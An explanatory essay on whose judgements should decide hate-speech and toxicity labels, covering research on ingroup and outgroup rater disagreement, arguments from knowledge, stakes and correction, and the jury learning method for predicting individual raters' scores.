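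*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) compared how ingroup and outgroup raters labelled the emotions in tweets, some of which used a lot of African American English. Ingroup raters generally saw more emotion, whether or not the tweets used the dialect, but outgroup raters saw more disgust in tweets that used it heavily. This is consistent with outgroup raters misreading the dialect as hostile, although the raters were not judging offensiveness.

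Reclaimed slurs are hard to rate because their meaning depends on who is speaking, and raters usually see only the text. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) studied 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs, which target Black people, LGBTQ people and women. Members of these groups said whether a moderation system should report each post as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the targeted group and then if the author did not. For the slurs against Black and LGBTQ people, raters tended to want fewer posts reported if the author was a member of the group.

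The researchers compared Perspective's identity-attack score for each post with the share of raters who would report it. For the slur against Black people, the average difference was 0.42 when raters assumed a Black author and 0.14 when they assumed a non-Black author. Perspective gave every post with that word a score of at least 0.40. For the slur against LGBTQ people, Perspective matched the raters almost equally well whichever author they assumed, and for the one against women, it matched them slightly better when they assumed a female author. Perspective also gave a high score to a post about smoking that used a British word for cigarettes spelled like the slur against gay men.

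Ingroup raters agreed little among themselves, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.06 and 0.21 for the three slurs. Knowing the author's group would help a rater, but it would not settle every case. Only 21 people took part, and the researchers recruited them through professional networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, so they may not be typical. The study had no outgroup raters, so it cannot show how often outsiders misjudge reclaimed slurs.

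*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) tests classifiers on tweets by gender-queer authors, with different slurs swapped in. Gender-queer people judged which versions were harmful. Chance and colleagues cite this work as evidence that classifiers flag reclaimed slurs too often. The tests in *SLAyiNG* (2025), a dataset of queer slang, suggest the same.

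Dialect and reclaimed slurs probably explain little of the amplified harm in ModelCitizens, because a machine wrote the statements and most of them are about a group rather than written in its members' style. Suvarna and colleagues suggest instead that Americans have become more sensitive about some of these groups, and that this leads outsiders to overestimate harm to them.

### When ingroup raters see more harm

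Studies of hostile posts often find the opposite pattern. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, analysed 135,556 labels that 8,472 people gave to real posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. They compared how raters with and without a given trait labelled the same posts. Members of a group were slightly more likely than other raters to see hate against that group, though this did not hold for every group.

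These results may differ from those of ModelCitizens because the posts or the question were different. These raters said whether a post contained hate, so outsiders did not have to guess how its targets would feel. The effect is easy to miss in broad averages. In the same collection of ratings, *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) reports mean hate scores of 0.07 for White raters and 0.03 for all other raters, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. A real difference could be hidden because that comparison combines every non-White group and because the scoring method corrects for how severely each person rates.

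*On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) reports that a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues found Black raters more likely than White raters to see offence in posts that attack Black people. This is compatible with the findings on dialect, because White raters could underestimate the harm in attacks on Black people and also overestimate the harm in Black people's everyday speech. A priority rule would then add flags to some texts and remove them from others, but only if the developer treats Black raters as the ingroup for both kinds of text. A rule that applies only when a text targets a group might not give Black raters priority in rating a friendly tweet in African American English, because the tweet targets no one.

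Experiments also find that people react more strongly to abuse of their own group. Pabian showed online hate speech to 633 adults aged 18 to 25, who found it more offensive when they had the targeted characteristic. Experience of prejudice could explain this, but so could loyalty to the group. In *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (2025), supporters and opponents of vaccination flagged 55.3% of abuse aimed at their own side and 49.4% of abuse aimed at the other. Being on the targeted side was enough to raise the rate slightly, even though the abuse contained no reclaimed words or unfamiliar stereotypes that outsiders might misunderstand.

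### Evidence from outside the United States

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, used a dataset of 6,920 tweets in English and Spanish. The dataset's 725 raters came from 45 countries, and each tweet had six raters, who judged whether it was related to sexism. After accounting for differences between tweets and between individual raters, the researchers found that women's odds of labelling a tweet sexist were about 6% higher than men's, which was not a significant difference.

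The majority labels of women and men matched on 74% of tweets, which Mohammadi and colleagues describe as consistency between the sexes. In ModelCitizens, ingroup and outgroup labels matched on 72.5% of posts, and Suvarna and colleagues cite the other 27.5% as evidence that the groups see toxicity differently. These figures are nearly the same, and neither means much unless we know how often two panels from the same group would match.

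Where raters lived made more difference to their ratings than their sex did. The odds of a "sexist" label were 0.06 times as high for raters in Africa as for raters in Europe. A finding about American women, for example, may therefore not apply to women elsewhere.

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) recruited 59 people in Canada and 45 in the United States for *Activating the Annotator*. Half had direct experience relevant to the posts, such as being a migrant or belonging to a religious minority. The 30 posts, on immigration, religion and gender, contained no slurs or open threats. The researchers had designed them so that people with experience of the targeted group would plausibly read them differently from other people, but the two halves gave similar harm ratings (*p* = 0.61). With only 104 raters, the study could have missed a modest difference. Some people in the experienced half may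 also have belonged to a different minority from the one a post was about.

Before rating, 60 of the participants read a short scenario and discussed their own experience of the topic with a chatbot. Their harm ratings averaged 3.12 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.78 for the others. The increase appeared in both halves of the sample and was larger among people without the relevant experience. The conversation may have reminded people of things they knew but would not have considered. It may also have led them to think the researchers expected them to find harm, but their ratings became more varied, which would be surprising if everyone had simply followed that cue.

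## Why might a targeted group's judgement count for more, and what are the objections?

Fleisig and colleagues give two reasons for labels to follow the ingroup's view when ingroup and outgroup raters disagree about a text. Ingroup members probably have the most relevant experience of the harms the group faces, and a harmful text affects them most. Other researchers add that the usual ways of collecting ratings already favour people outside the group, so giving the ingroup extra weight would correct an imbalance.

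These reasons could support giving ingroup raters different amounts of influence. A developer might only consult them, by collecting and reading their ratings before choosing a label. It might instead give their ratings extra weight, for example through a weighted vote or reserved seats on a panel. Or it might give them final authority, so that a majority of ingroup raters decides the label alone.

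### The argument from knowledge

1. Whether a text demeans a group often depends on facts that the text does not state, such as what a code word means or how people have used a stereotype in the past.
2. Members of the group are more likely than other people to know these facts.
3. Raters who know these facts judge the text more accurately.
4. So when ingroup and outgroup raters disagree, the ingroup raters are more likely to be right.

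Raters sometimes miss what a text is about. Lobo, Daga and Alani (2022), in *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs*, found that 3% of a sample of 19,000 texts used terms associated with frequently attacked gender and sexual-orientation groups that the raters had failed to identify. The share could be much larger among texts about those groups. However, a rater who misses the target may still recognise that a text is hostile.

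Local knowledge can matter as much as membership of a broad social group. Fleisig and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Desmond Patton and colleagues, in which people who knew the community's language made better-informed judgements about gang-related tweets than raters who did not.

Philosophers who work on standpoint theory have examined the second premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* lists three main claims: that people's knowledge depends on their social position, that marginalised groups are better placed to notice some things and ask some questions, and that research on power should start from their lives. Some claims of this kind are uncontroversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* gives the example of car mechanics, who are better placed than car owners to know what is wrong with a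 car.

The advantage usually covers only contested topics connected with a group's own subordination. This fits a rule that gives priority to raters from the group a post targets, because being gay might help someone judge a post about gay people but would not make them an expert on posts about immigrants.

According to Tilton's *That's Above My Paygrade* (2024), standpoint theorists reject the idea that marginalised people automatically know better. They distinguish the perspective that comes with a social position from a standpoint, a critical understanding of how oppression works that takes effort to achieve. A rule that gives extra weight to everyone who reports belonging to a targeted group does so whether or not they have achieved a standpoint.

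A developer could reply that they use group membership only as a proxy for knowledge, because members may know more on average and testing each rater's understanding of each group would be expensive. The blog post *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* allows for this use of social position, as a stand-in for sources of knowledge we cannot observe.

The theory is also difficult to apply to ratings. In Tilton's opening example, a woman in a philosophy department can probably say more accurately than a man whether the department is sexist, partly because she has seen things he has not. But raters all read the same text, so an ingroup rater's advantage must come from background knowledge, some of which other people may be able to learn.

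### Can supplied knowledge replace membership?

In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Zeerak Waseem compared amateur raters with feminist and anti-racist activists. The amateurs labelled more items as hate speech, and Chance and colleagues note that this happened even though both groups had received training. Waseem chose the activists for their knowledge, not their membership of a targeted group, so the result suggests that expertise changes ratings but provides little evidence about the effect of membership. It also suggests that better-informed raters will not always find more hidden harm, because they may recognise that an alarming word is harmless in its context.

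An experiment published in 2024 tested whether background information can make up for the knowledge outsiders lack. The researchers added explanations of hate speech terms that general raters were less likely to know, and compared how well members and non-members of the targeted groups agreed before and after seeing them. The explanations increased agreement by up to 11.3% on average and brought the non-members' ratings closer to the members'.

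This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from vocabulary, which a glossary can fix more cheaply than recruiting ingroup raters for every text. But the figure is an increase in agreement, so the gap may not have closed. Whoever writes the glossary may also need help from members of the group, especially when people invent new code words to avoid detection.

Definitions are less useful when a word's meaning depends on who is using it and why. Hoeken, Zarriess and Alacam (2024) collected about 4,000 examples of words in context and had three people judge each one. They found that a word's definition did not always show whether a particular use was hateful. Adding definitions improved a model's predictions overall, but not for words whose connotations varied. Even if a glossary listed both the hostile and friendly senses of a reclaimed slur, a rater would still have to decide which one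 the writer meant.

Giving raters a definition of hate speech seems to help even less. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) asked two groups of internet users about potentially hateful messages related to the European refugee crisis, and showed only one group a definition of hate speech. That group's views moved partway towards the definition, but its ratings were no more reliable than the other group's.

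A better test of what membership adds would compare how often well-briefed outsiders agree with a panel of group members and how often two panels of members agree with each other. If the rates were about the same, there would be little reason to think that membership adds knowledge beyond the briefing. Outsiders might not need to agree with members very often to match that rate, because members often disagree among themselves about reclaimed slurs.

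In *Subjective Isms?*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argue that even thorough guidelines cannot replace a lifetime of experience. (Talat wrote the 2016 paper, then publishing as Waseem.) As evidence, they cite a 2021 study by Savannah Larimore and colleagues, which they describe as finding white raters "far less competent" than Black raters at identifying anti-Black racism.

A difference between two groups' ratings shows that one group is the better judge only if there is some other way to tell which group is right. A record of how people have used a code word could provide that check, but it is hard to say what could do so for a joke that half the targeted group finds harmless.

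Outsiders can also learn without a briefing. Tilton compares two white feminist writers of the 1970s. Susan Brownmiller's 1975 book on rape drew on the racist myth that Black men are especially likely to be rapists. Gerda Lerner had criticised the same myth three years earlier and explained how it also harmed Black women. Tilton concludes that a dominant social position is a real disadvantage that people can overcome, and that saying they can't gives them an excuse to stay ignorant.

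### The argument from stakes

Even if outsiders could learn everything that members know, members might still deserve more influence because they have more to lose:

1. A label affects whether people see a text, so a wrong label has costs.
2. If a harmful text stays up, members of the targeted group bear most of the cost.
3. People should have influence over a decision in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose from it.
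4. So the targeted group should have more influence over the label than other people.

The third premise is a version of the all-affected principle from democratic theory. In *After the Revolution?* (1970), the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. On its own, this would give the targeted group a say, but no more than anyone else affected. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey defend the stronger version, that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it.

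Someone still has to decide who counts as affected. Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), argued that the principle of giving a vote to everyone affected by a decision would, taken literally, give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. The same problem arises for a public post, which anyone might read.

People who write posts also have a stake in how they are labelled, and they may belong to the targeted group. Chance and colleagues describe reclaimed slurs as a source of solidarity and shared identity, and they cite earlier research in which Black, trans and gender-queer users had their content removed disproportionately often. Flagging too much can therefore hurt the same group as flagging too little. This is a reason to listen to ingroup raters when they say a text is harmless, as well as when they object to one. It does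 not settle what to do when some members want to use a word and others do not want to read it.

People outside the group who write about it have interests too. If the earlier complaint about a religious community's treatment of gay people is true, removing it hides a real wrong, however hurtful members of the community find it.

Proportional influence may also be too weak to change a label. In the earlier example, two of three ingroup raters and one of seven outgroup raters flag a text. If each ingroup rater has three times as much at stake and so gets three votes, the flagged share is (3 × 2 + 1) / (3 × 3 + 7), or 44%, and the text is still labelled "not offensive". The label would change only if each ingroup rater got more than five votes. Justifying that weight would require showing that the ingroup's stake is more than five times as large, and there is no agreed way to measure such stakes.

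A more basic problem is that the raters are usually not the people affected. They are paid to judge posts they might otherwise never have seen, and nobody in the targeted group chose them as representatives. At most, one can argue that ingroup raters share interests with the people who will see the post.

Even that may be wrong if the raters are unusual members of their group. In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò warns that people who reach influential settings often already had some social advantage, so deferring to them by default can work against the interests of the wider group. A rating task has much less influence than the newsrooms he has in mind, but it also selects people, as when Chance and colleagues recruited through professional networks.

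### Judging one's own case

Having a stake in a decision can also be a reason to keep someone from making it. An old legal maxim holds that nobody should be a judge in their own case. In *Dr. Bonham's Case* (1610), the English judge Edward Coke applied it to the College of Physicians, which could fine people for practising medicine without its licence and keep half the money. Giving ingroup raters final authority raises a similar worry, because they would decide whether someone had wronged their own group. There is some evidence of such a bias. In the study of abuse between supporters and opponents of vaccination, people flagged abuse of their own side slightly more often.

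The usual reply is that outgroup raters are not neutral either. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) describes research by Roussos and Dovidio in which people with more anti-Black prejudice were less likely to see hate speech against Black people as a hate crime, and more likely to defend it as free speech. People with little prejudice also applied different standards, considering an act more of a hate crime, and less protected by free speech, when its target was Black rather than White.

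Stereotypes can affect raters too. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) found that inexperienced raters who saw a group as competent were more sensitive to hate speech against it and disagreed less about it. Groups that people commonly see as incompetent may therefore get less protection when outsiders rate the text. Cercas Curry and colleagues suggest that people also avoid calling a statement homophobic or racist if they agree with it, because the label would then apply to them too.

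These findings show that outsiders can be biased, but not that all are. They also suggest that developers could choose raters by their attitudes instead of their identities, though this would probably be worse, since a developer could get almost any label by choosing people whose opinions would produce it.

In *Federalist No. 10* (1787), James Madison accepted the maxim that no one should judge their own case, but pointed out that legislatures break it all the time. When they make laws about debt, for example, creditors and debtors are both parties and judges, and the larger side can be expected to win. Majority vote on a text about a small group has the same flaw if the raters outside the group are partial. The maxim therefore supports majority vote over a priority rule only if raters outside the group have less interest in the outcome than those inside it. That will be true of some texts,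 such as an insult to a group most raters have never thought about, but it is less likely for a post about relations between men and women.

If neither group is neutral, it makes sense to prevent either from deciding alone. Commercial arbitration often works this way, with each side appointing one arbitrator and a third person acting as chair. Reserving seats on a panel of raters could have a similar effect, although it may be impossible to find a neutral chair for a dispute about sexism.

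### The argument from correction

A developer might accept that every rater should count equally and still think the present system falls short of this. The argument from correction is that the usual procedures already give some people's views too much influence, and that developers who know this should offset it.

There is good support for the first premise. Raters from small groups are scarce, and *The Consensus Trap*, by Munir and colleagues, describes several ways in which the usual procedures also discourage dissent. Projects often choose raters who are fast, have been accurate in the past and rarely disagree with others. Raters who need the money may give the answers they think the client wants, to avoid losing pay. Projects also often treat Western norms as universal. Chance and colleagues cite a study by Santy and colleagues in which datasets and models disproportionately reflected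 the views of white, Western, college-educated raters.

Munir and colleagues use two Sanskrit terms to describe the conflict over how to weigh raters' judgements. *Niti* is justice as consistent rules and institutions, and *nyaya* is justice as the removal of actual injustices. A majority vote that counts every rater equally is fair in the sense of *niti*, but it may be unfair in the sense of *nyaya* if it repeatedly leaves one group unprotected.

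Fair sampling requires only a limited correction, though. Suppose a group makes up 13% of the population but only 6% of the rater pool. Each rater from the group would need (0.13 / 0.87) / (0.06 / 0.94), or about 2.3 votes, to restore the group's share. The group would then have 13% of the influence and could still be outvoted on every text about itself.

This kind of correction also does not depend on whom a text targets. Members of a group that is scarce in the pool should get 2.3 votes on all texts, including those about other people. A group that is well represented should get no extra votes, even on texts about itself. In the Kumar data, 52% of the raters were women, so this argument gives no reason to favour women's ratings of posts about women, though the arguments from knowledge and stakes still might.

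Someone could answer that a permanent minority suffers an injustice even when the pool of raters matches the population, because it loses whenever it disagrees with everyone else. This answer depends on the argument from stakes. People often lose votes without being wronged, so to explain why losing these votes is worse, the defender has to add that they concern the group's own treatment.

More directly, projects that drop raters for disagreeing with the majority should stop. Otherwise, they could recruit more ingroup raters and then penalise them for giving the views they were hired to provide.

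### Offence and hate speech

All three arguments leave open what the raters are judging. Cercas Curry and colleagues argue that researchers often confuse hate with offence. They use "hate" to mean racism, sexism and other prejudices, which they call "isms". These prejudices depend on stereotypes that a culture shares, so whether a statement expresses one does not depend on how any reader feels about it. Offence is an individual experience, and only the person who has it can know how strong it is.

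Offence and hate speech can each occur without the other. The claim that women need to be protected may offend few readers, including women, but Cercas Curry and colleagues consider it sexist because it presents women as weaker. Burning an American flag is more likely to offend an American than a European, yet it need not express any stereotype about Americans. If this distinction is right, collecting more ratings of offence measures offence more precisely but doesn't determine whether a text is hate speech.

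Published definitions do not all draw the line in the same place. *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions* (2024) includes several, and they differ in how much a targeted group's reaction can settle:

| Hate speech as... | What raters need to judge | What the ingroup's offence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Speech that offends a group by discriminating against it | The group's reaction, and whether the text discriminates | Part of the answer |
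| Speech that degrades or intimidates a group | The text's meaning and its effect on the group | Useful evidence, especially of intimidation |
| Speech that expresses hatred of a group | The author's attitude | Indirect evidence |
| Speech likely to incite violence or prejudice against a group | The text's effect on other readers | Little |

Under the last definition, a member of the targeted group may have learned from experience which words tend to come before violence. But this is knowledge about how other people behave, which a rating of how offensive the text feels does not record.

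Many rating tasks mix these questions. ModelCitizens, for example, asked about offence and harm together. Ross and colleagues asked separately whether each message was hate speech, whether it should be banned and how offensive it was. Separate questions let a rater say that a message is deeply offensive but should not be banned, which a single scale cannot show.

Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend asking raters whether a text refers to stereotypes about a group. They also recommend involving experts such as feminist scholars and activists, and otherwise choosing raters with relevant lived experience, though they add that belonging to the targeted group may not be enough. They largely agree with Fleisig and colleagues about who should rate texts, but they want to change the question raters answer. They would also let raters say when they lack the experience to judge a text.

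The new question also has problems. A post that quotes a stereotype to reject it still refers to that stereotype, so raters would need to know whether the author endorses it. If a culture determines what counts as a stereotype, someone has to decide which culture, since a minority and the wider society may understand the same remark differently. Cercas Curry and colleagues accept that the boundaries are fuzzy and want communities to keep negotiating them. That is a reasonable way to treat social norms, but it will not always give a developer a single correct label.

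The philosopher Joel Feinberg drew a related distinction between offence and harm. *Harm to Others* (1984) defines harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests, such as their safety, health or livelihood. *Offense to Others* (1985) treats offence as an unpleasant state of mind, such as disgust, shame or anger, that someone else wrongfully causes. Feinberg thought the law could sometimes restrict offensive conduct, but that offence was usually less serious than harm.

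In his test for restricting offensive conduct, Feinberg considers how intense and lasting the offence is, how many people it affects, how easily they could have avoided it and whether they accepted the risk. He gives less weight to offence that results from abnormal sensitivity. He weighs the offence against the case for the conduct, which depends on its importance to the person doing it, its value to society, whether it could happen elsewhere and whether the person acts out of spite.

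He was writing about criminal law, and a website may reasonably remove posts that a state should not punish. But his test shows how much an offence rating leaves out. A score of 4 from every ingroup rater is good evidence that the offence is intense and widespread, but it doesn't measure the author's reasons or what readers would lose if the post were removed. Offence ratings can also miss harm. A false rumour that members of a group are poisoning wells could lead to an attack even if it circulates only among people who believe it, so that nobody in the group sees it to be offended.

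Some philosophers give emotions more credit as evidence. Walter and Mossner (2026) ask in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions* whether oppression can bring an emotional advantage as well as an advantage in knowledge. If people who have often faced contempt become quicker to sense it in a remark, their offence could be a sign that the remark is demeaning. Their offence would then be useful evidence of hate speech, though it wouldn't be what makes the text hateful.

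### How much influence does each argument support?

According to the argument from knowledge, the weight given to ingroup raters should depend on how much more accurate they are than outgroup raters. Suppose a text has a correct label, which ingroup raters find 80% of the time and outgroup raters find 65% of the time, and all raters make mistakes independently. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) that, if both labels are equally likely in advance, the rule most likely to pick the correct one gives each rater a weight of ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is that rater's chance of being right.

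An ingroup rater's weight is then ln(0.80 / 0.20), or 1.39, and an outgroup rater's is ln(0.65 / 0.35), or 0.62, so each ingroup vote counts as much as about 2.2 outgroup votes. This would not change the label in the earlier example, which requires a weight above 5. For the label to change, the outgroup raters' accuracy would have to be close to chance, below about 57%.

The result changes if the outsiders all make the same mistake. If a post uses a code word that none of them knows, their votes against flagging it repeat a single error. If the seven outgroup ratings together carry no more information than one vote against flagging, with a weight of 0.62, the ingroup's two-to-one majority, with a net weight of 1.39, would decide the label. The argument from knowledge therefore comes closest to justifying final authority for the targeted group when texts have hidden meanings. But a glossary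 might also help outsiders most with those texts, and once they understood the code word, there would be less reason to override them.

A targeted group's greater stake in the decision can justify giving its ratings extra weight even when no one is a better judge of what is offensive. It justifies giving the group the final say only when hardly anyone else has a serious interest in the decision. That might be true of a forum that a group runs for its own members, but not of a large public platform, where authors and other readers also have something to lose. The argument from correction justifies only enough extra weight to undo a measurable imbalance, and none once the imbalance is gone.

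*Zetetic standpoint epistemology* argues only for seeking out the evidence that oppressed people have, and leaves open whether moral reasons could justify something closer to full deference. Past mistreatment might be such a reason, since a platform that has ignored a group's complaints for years could owe the group more than a fair hearing. But such an obligation would not make the group's ratings more accurate.

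Fleisig and colleagues propose less than their two arguments might seem to allow. They suggest using predicted ingroup ratings to find texts that the majority may have mislabelled, and sending those texts to human moderators or collecting more ratings from the community. All three arguments support this kind of consultation. But it requires people to say which group they belong to, which Fleisig and colleagues warn may be unsafe in countries where the group faces serious persecution.

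## How does jury learning decide whose ratings count?

A priority rule needs ratings from the targeted group, and most texts have none. Jury learning predicts the missing ratings. Gordon and colleagues trained a model to estimate how each rater in the Kumar data would score a new comment. A developer then chooses which kinds of rater serve as jurors on the panel that decides the comment's label.

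### Predicting one person's rating

Jury learning borrows its method from film recommendations. A streaming service predicts what a customer will think of a film from that customer's past ratings and the ratings of people with similar tastes. Jury learning does the same for comments, but each comment is new and has no ratings yet, so the model relies on how people rated similar comments.

The model represents its inputs as embeddings, which are lists of numbers that it adjusts during training:

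- The text embedding comes from BERTweet, a language model trained on English tweets.
- The rater embedding is unique to each person and captures habits such as rating everything harshly.
- The group embeddings stand for the rater's gender, race, politics and other recorded traits. They let the model learn from everyone who shares a trait.

A Deep & Cross Network, a design from recommender systems, combines these lists. Its "cross" part multiplies inputs. If *x*₀ is the combined list and *x*ₗ is the output of layer *l*, the next layer in the standard design computes *x*ₗ₊₁ = *x*₀ ⊙ (*W*ₗ*x*ₗ + *b*ₗ) + *x*ₗ, where ⊙ means multiplying two lists number by number, and the model learns *W*ₗ and *b*ₗ during training. Suppose one number is high when a comment uses African American English and another is high when the rater knows the dialect. Their product is high only when both are true, so the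 model can lower its prediction for that combination alone. Real embeddings rarely have such clear meanings. The "deep" part uses ordinary neural network layers to find less direct patterns. The network outputs one predicted rating from 0 to 4.

Training reduces the squared gap between each predicted rating and the rating the person gave. Gordon and colleagues first trained BERTweet on a large toxicity dataset from Jigsaw. They then trained the whole system for two passes through the Kumar data, froze BERTweet, and trained the remaining parts for eight more passes. Language models like BERTweet soon begin to memorise their training examples, while the new parts need longer to learn.

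The model uses information about the rater as well as the text, so it can predict a 4 for one person and a 0 for another. But most raters supplied only 20 ratings, so the model fills the gaps with what it has learned from similar people. Gordon and colleagues warn that it can rely on them too much and replace an unusual person's view with a typical one.

### From predicted ratings to a verdict

The developer first describes the seats. The default is twelve, as in an American trial, and a seat can be as broad as "a woman" or as narrow as "a Black LGBTQ+ woman". For each comment, the system then takes four steps:

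1. It fills each seat with a randomly chosen rater who fits the description.
2. It predicts each juror's rating and averages them.
3. It repeats this until it has 100 juries with the same make-up but different people.
4. It takes the median of the 100 averages and labels the comment toxic if the result is above 1 ("slightly toxic").

If there were only five juries, with averages of 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.9, the median would be 1.1 and the label "toxic". The system would also report that the juries split three to two. The median stops a few odd juries, or a few badly predicted jurors, from deciding the label. It does not help if the model makes the same error for every juror, for example by missing a code word in the comment.

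Averaging the jurors' ratings gives weight to strong feelings. If four jurors give a comment a 4 and the other eight give it a 0, the average is 1.33, so the comment counts as toxic even though two-thirds of the jury saw nothing wrong with it. A majority vote would have labelled it non-toxic. But the most offended juror doesn't decide the label alone, because a single 4 and eleven 0s average only 0.33.

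Four reserved seats can therefore be enough to flag a text, but they are less effective at clearing one because no juror can rate a text below 0. If four ingroup jurors rate a reclaimed slur 0 and the other eight give it an average of 2, the score is again 1.33 and the slur is still labelled toxic.

### Conditional and counterfactual juries

A fixed jury with extra seats for Black women gives them extra influence over every comment, including those about other people. A conditional jury allocates its seats according to each comment's content. Gordon and colleagues' hashtag code is a simple conditional jury, and they also suggest using software that sorts texts by subject. Only conditional juries give priority specifically to the group a text targets, but the researchers tested only fixed juries.

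A counterfactual jury shows how close a verdict was by finding the smallest change of seats that would reverse it. The system minimises the sum of (*pₖ* − *p\*ₖ*)², where *pₖ* is the number of seats group *k* has now and *p\*ₖ* is the number it would have on the new jury. The new seats must still add up to twelve, and the new average score, Σ*p\*ₖsₖ*/12, where *sₖ* is group *k*'s predicted score, must fall on the other side of 1.

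Suppose the model predicts an average rating of 2.4 from the ingroup and 0.4 from the outgroup, and the ingroup has two of the twelve seats. The jury's score is (2 × 2.4 + 10 × 0.4)/12, or 0.73, which is below 1, so the jury's verdict is "not toxic". Three ingroup seats would give 0.90 and four would give 1.07. The counterfactual jury therefore has four ingroup members instead of two. If the model had predicted less than 1 for both groups, no split of the seats could have reversed the verdict.

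The formula squares the differences, so one large change can count for more than several small ones, and the "smallest" change is not always the one that moves the fewest seats. Moving two seats from one group to another gives 2² + 2² = 8. Moving three seats gives only 6 if three groups lose one each and three others gain one each.

Gordon and colleagues suggest that this kind of information could help an activist whose posts keep being removed learn whether the raters' politics were the reason. A moderator could also use it to find close decisions that deserve another review.

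### How accurate are the predictions?

Gordon and colleagues tested the model on 5,000 comments held out from training. They compared it with a standard BERTweet-based classifier, which makes one prediction per comment for all raters. The table shows the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between a predicted rating and the real one on the 0-to-4 scale.

| Raters | Standard classifier | Jury learning |
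|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| White | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Black | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Asian | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Hispanic | 0.87 | 0.57 |

The standard classifier was much worse at predicting Black raters' ratings than White raters' ratings, and jury learning removed most of that difference. Jury learning's errors are still large when it predicts a single juror's rating, since "not toxic" and "slightly toxic" are only 1 point apart.

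Most of the improvement came from information about the individual rater. When the researchers removed the rater embeddings and left only the group traits, the MAE was 0.81, so group traits alone account for 0.09 of the 0.29-point improvement. Gordon and colleagues welcome this as a sign that their model does not treat everyone in a group alike. It also means that a rater's race, gender and politics are fairly weak predictors of how that person will rate a typical comment. These traits might matter more for comments that target the rater's own group, but the researchers did not report separate results for those comments.

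Some of what the model learned about individuals may just be how strict they are. Kumar and colleagues had already made a standard classifier far more accurate by adding a fixed correction for each rater, as Gordon and colleagues note. Knowing that someone rates everything a point higher than average improves predictions, but it doesn't show which comments that person would see differently from other people.

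To test predictions for a whole jury, the researchers used 550 comments that ten people had rated. They compared each comment's average rating with the average of the model's ten predictions. The MAE was 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. If the model's errors for different jurors were unrelated, averaging ten predictions should have reduced the error from 0.61 for one juror to about 0.61/√10, or 0.19. The actual error was higher, which suggests that the model tends to misjudge some comments for several jurors at once.

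An error of 0.27 also makes counterfactual juries less informative. In the example above, each seat moved to the ingroup raised the score by 0.17, so an ordinary prediction error could change the score as much as moving one or two seats.

*Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a later, simpler method that does as well as jury learning on the same data. It uses a small neural network that takes an embedding of the comment and a description of the rater. With the comment alone, the network's MAE was 0.75. Adding the rater's demographics reduced this to 0.71, while adding past ratings reduced it to 0.66. With demographics, past ratings and survey answers together, the MAE was 0.61, the same as jury learning's.

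Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, rebuilt jury learning with a newer text model and tested it on five datasets, covering toxicity, offensiveness, politeness, chatbot safety and doctors' conversations with patients. It was often among the second-best methods but did much worse on the Kumar dataset. One possible reason is that only 40% of raters there appeared in both the training and test data, compared with at least 85% in the other four, and a rater embedding does not help predict the ratings of someone absent from the training data. This would be a problem for a developer who wants to add new members of a small group without first collecting ratings from each of them, but not for one who uses only jurors from the training data.

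### What moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on the chat platform Discord, to design juries. Each moderator saw a sample of comments from an imaginary platform and allocated twelve jury seats by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers excluded two juries from the analysis because their designers had used "Other" to mean "anyone".

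The raters behind a typical label in the Kumar data were 74% White. The moderators chose juries with 2.9 times as large a share of non-White members, or about nine seats in twelve instead of three, and 31.5 times as large a share of non-binary members. In explaining their choices, 13 of the 16 moderators mentioned diversity or equal representation, and ten said they had favoured groups that the sample comments targeted. Six expected their jury to label more comments toxic.

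The 18 moderators were not typical users. All were under 35, and 12 were White, three were multiracial and two were Asian. They also could not reserve jury seats by religion or sexual orientation, although many hateful comments target people for these traits.

On average, the moderators' juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's verdicts, mainly on divisive comments. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about comments whose verdict changed, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

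The moderators' choice of seats probably explains only some of these changes. The comparison was with the standard classifier, a different and less accurate model, so some verdicts would probably have changed even if the jury had matched the original raters. A better test would have compared jury learning using the moderators' seats with jury learning using the original mix. Gordon and colleagues also do not report how many changes added a flag and how many removed one.

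The study also does not show that the new verdicts were better. The researchers did not ask the people whom the comments targeted, or the users of a real platform, which verdicts they preferred. The jury model predicted the selected jurors' ratings more accurately than the standard classifier, with a mean absolute error of 0.62 instead of 1.05. This is evidence that the model represented the selected jurors, but it does not show that they were the right people to choose.

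### Who picks the jury?

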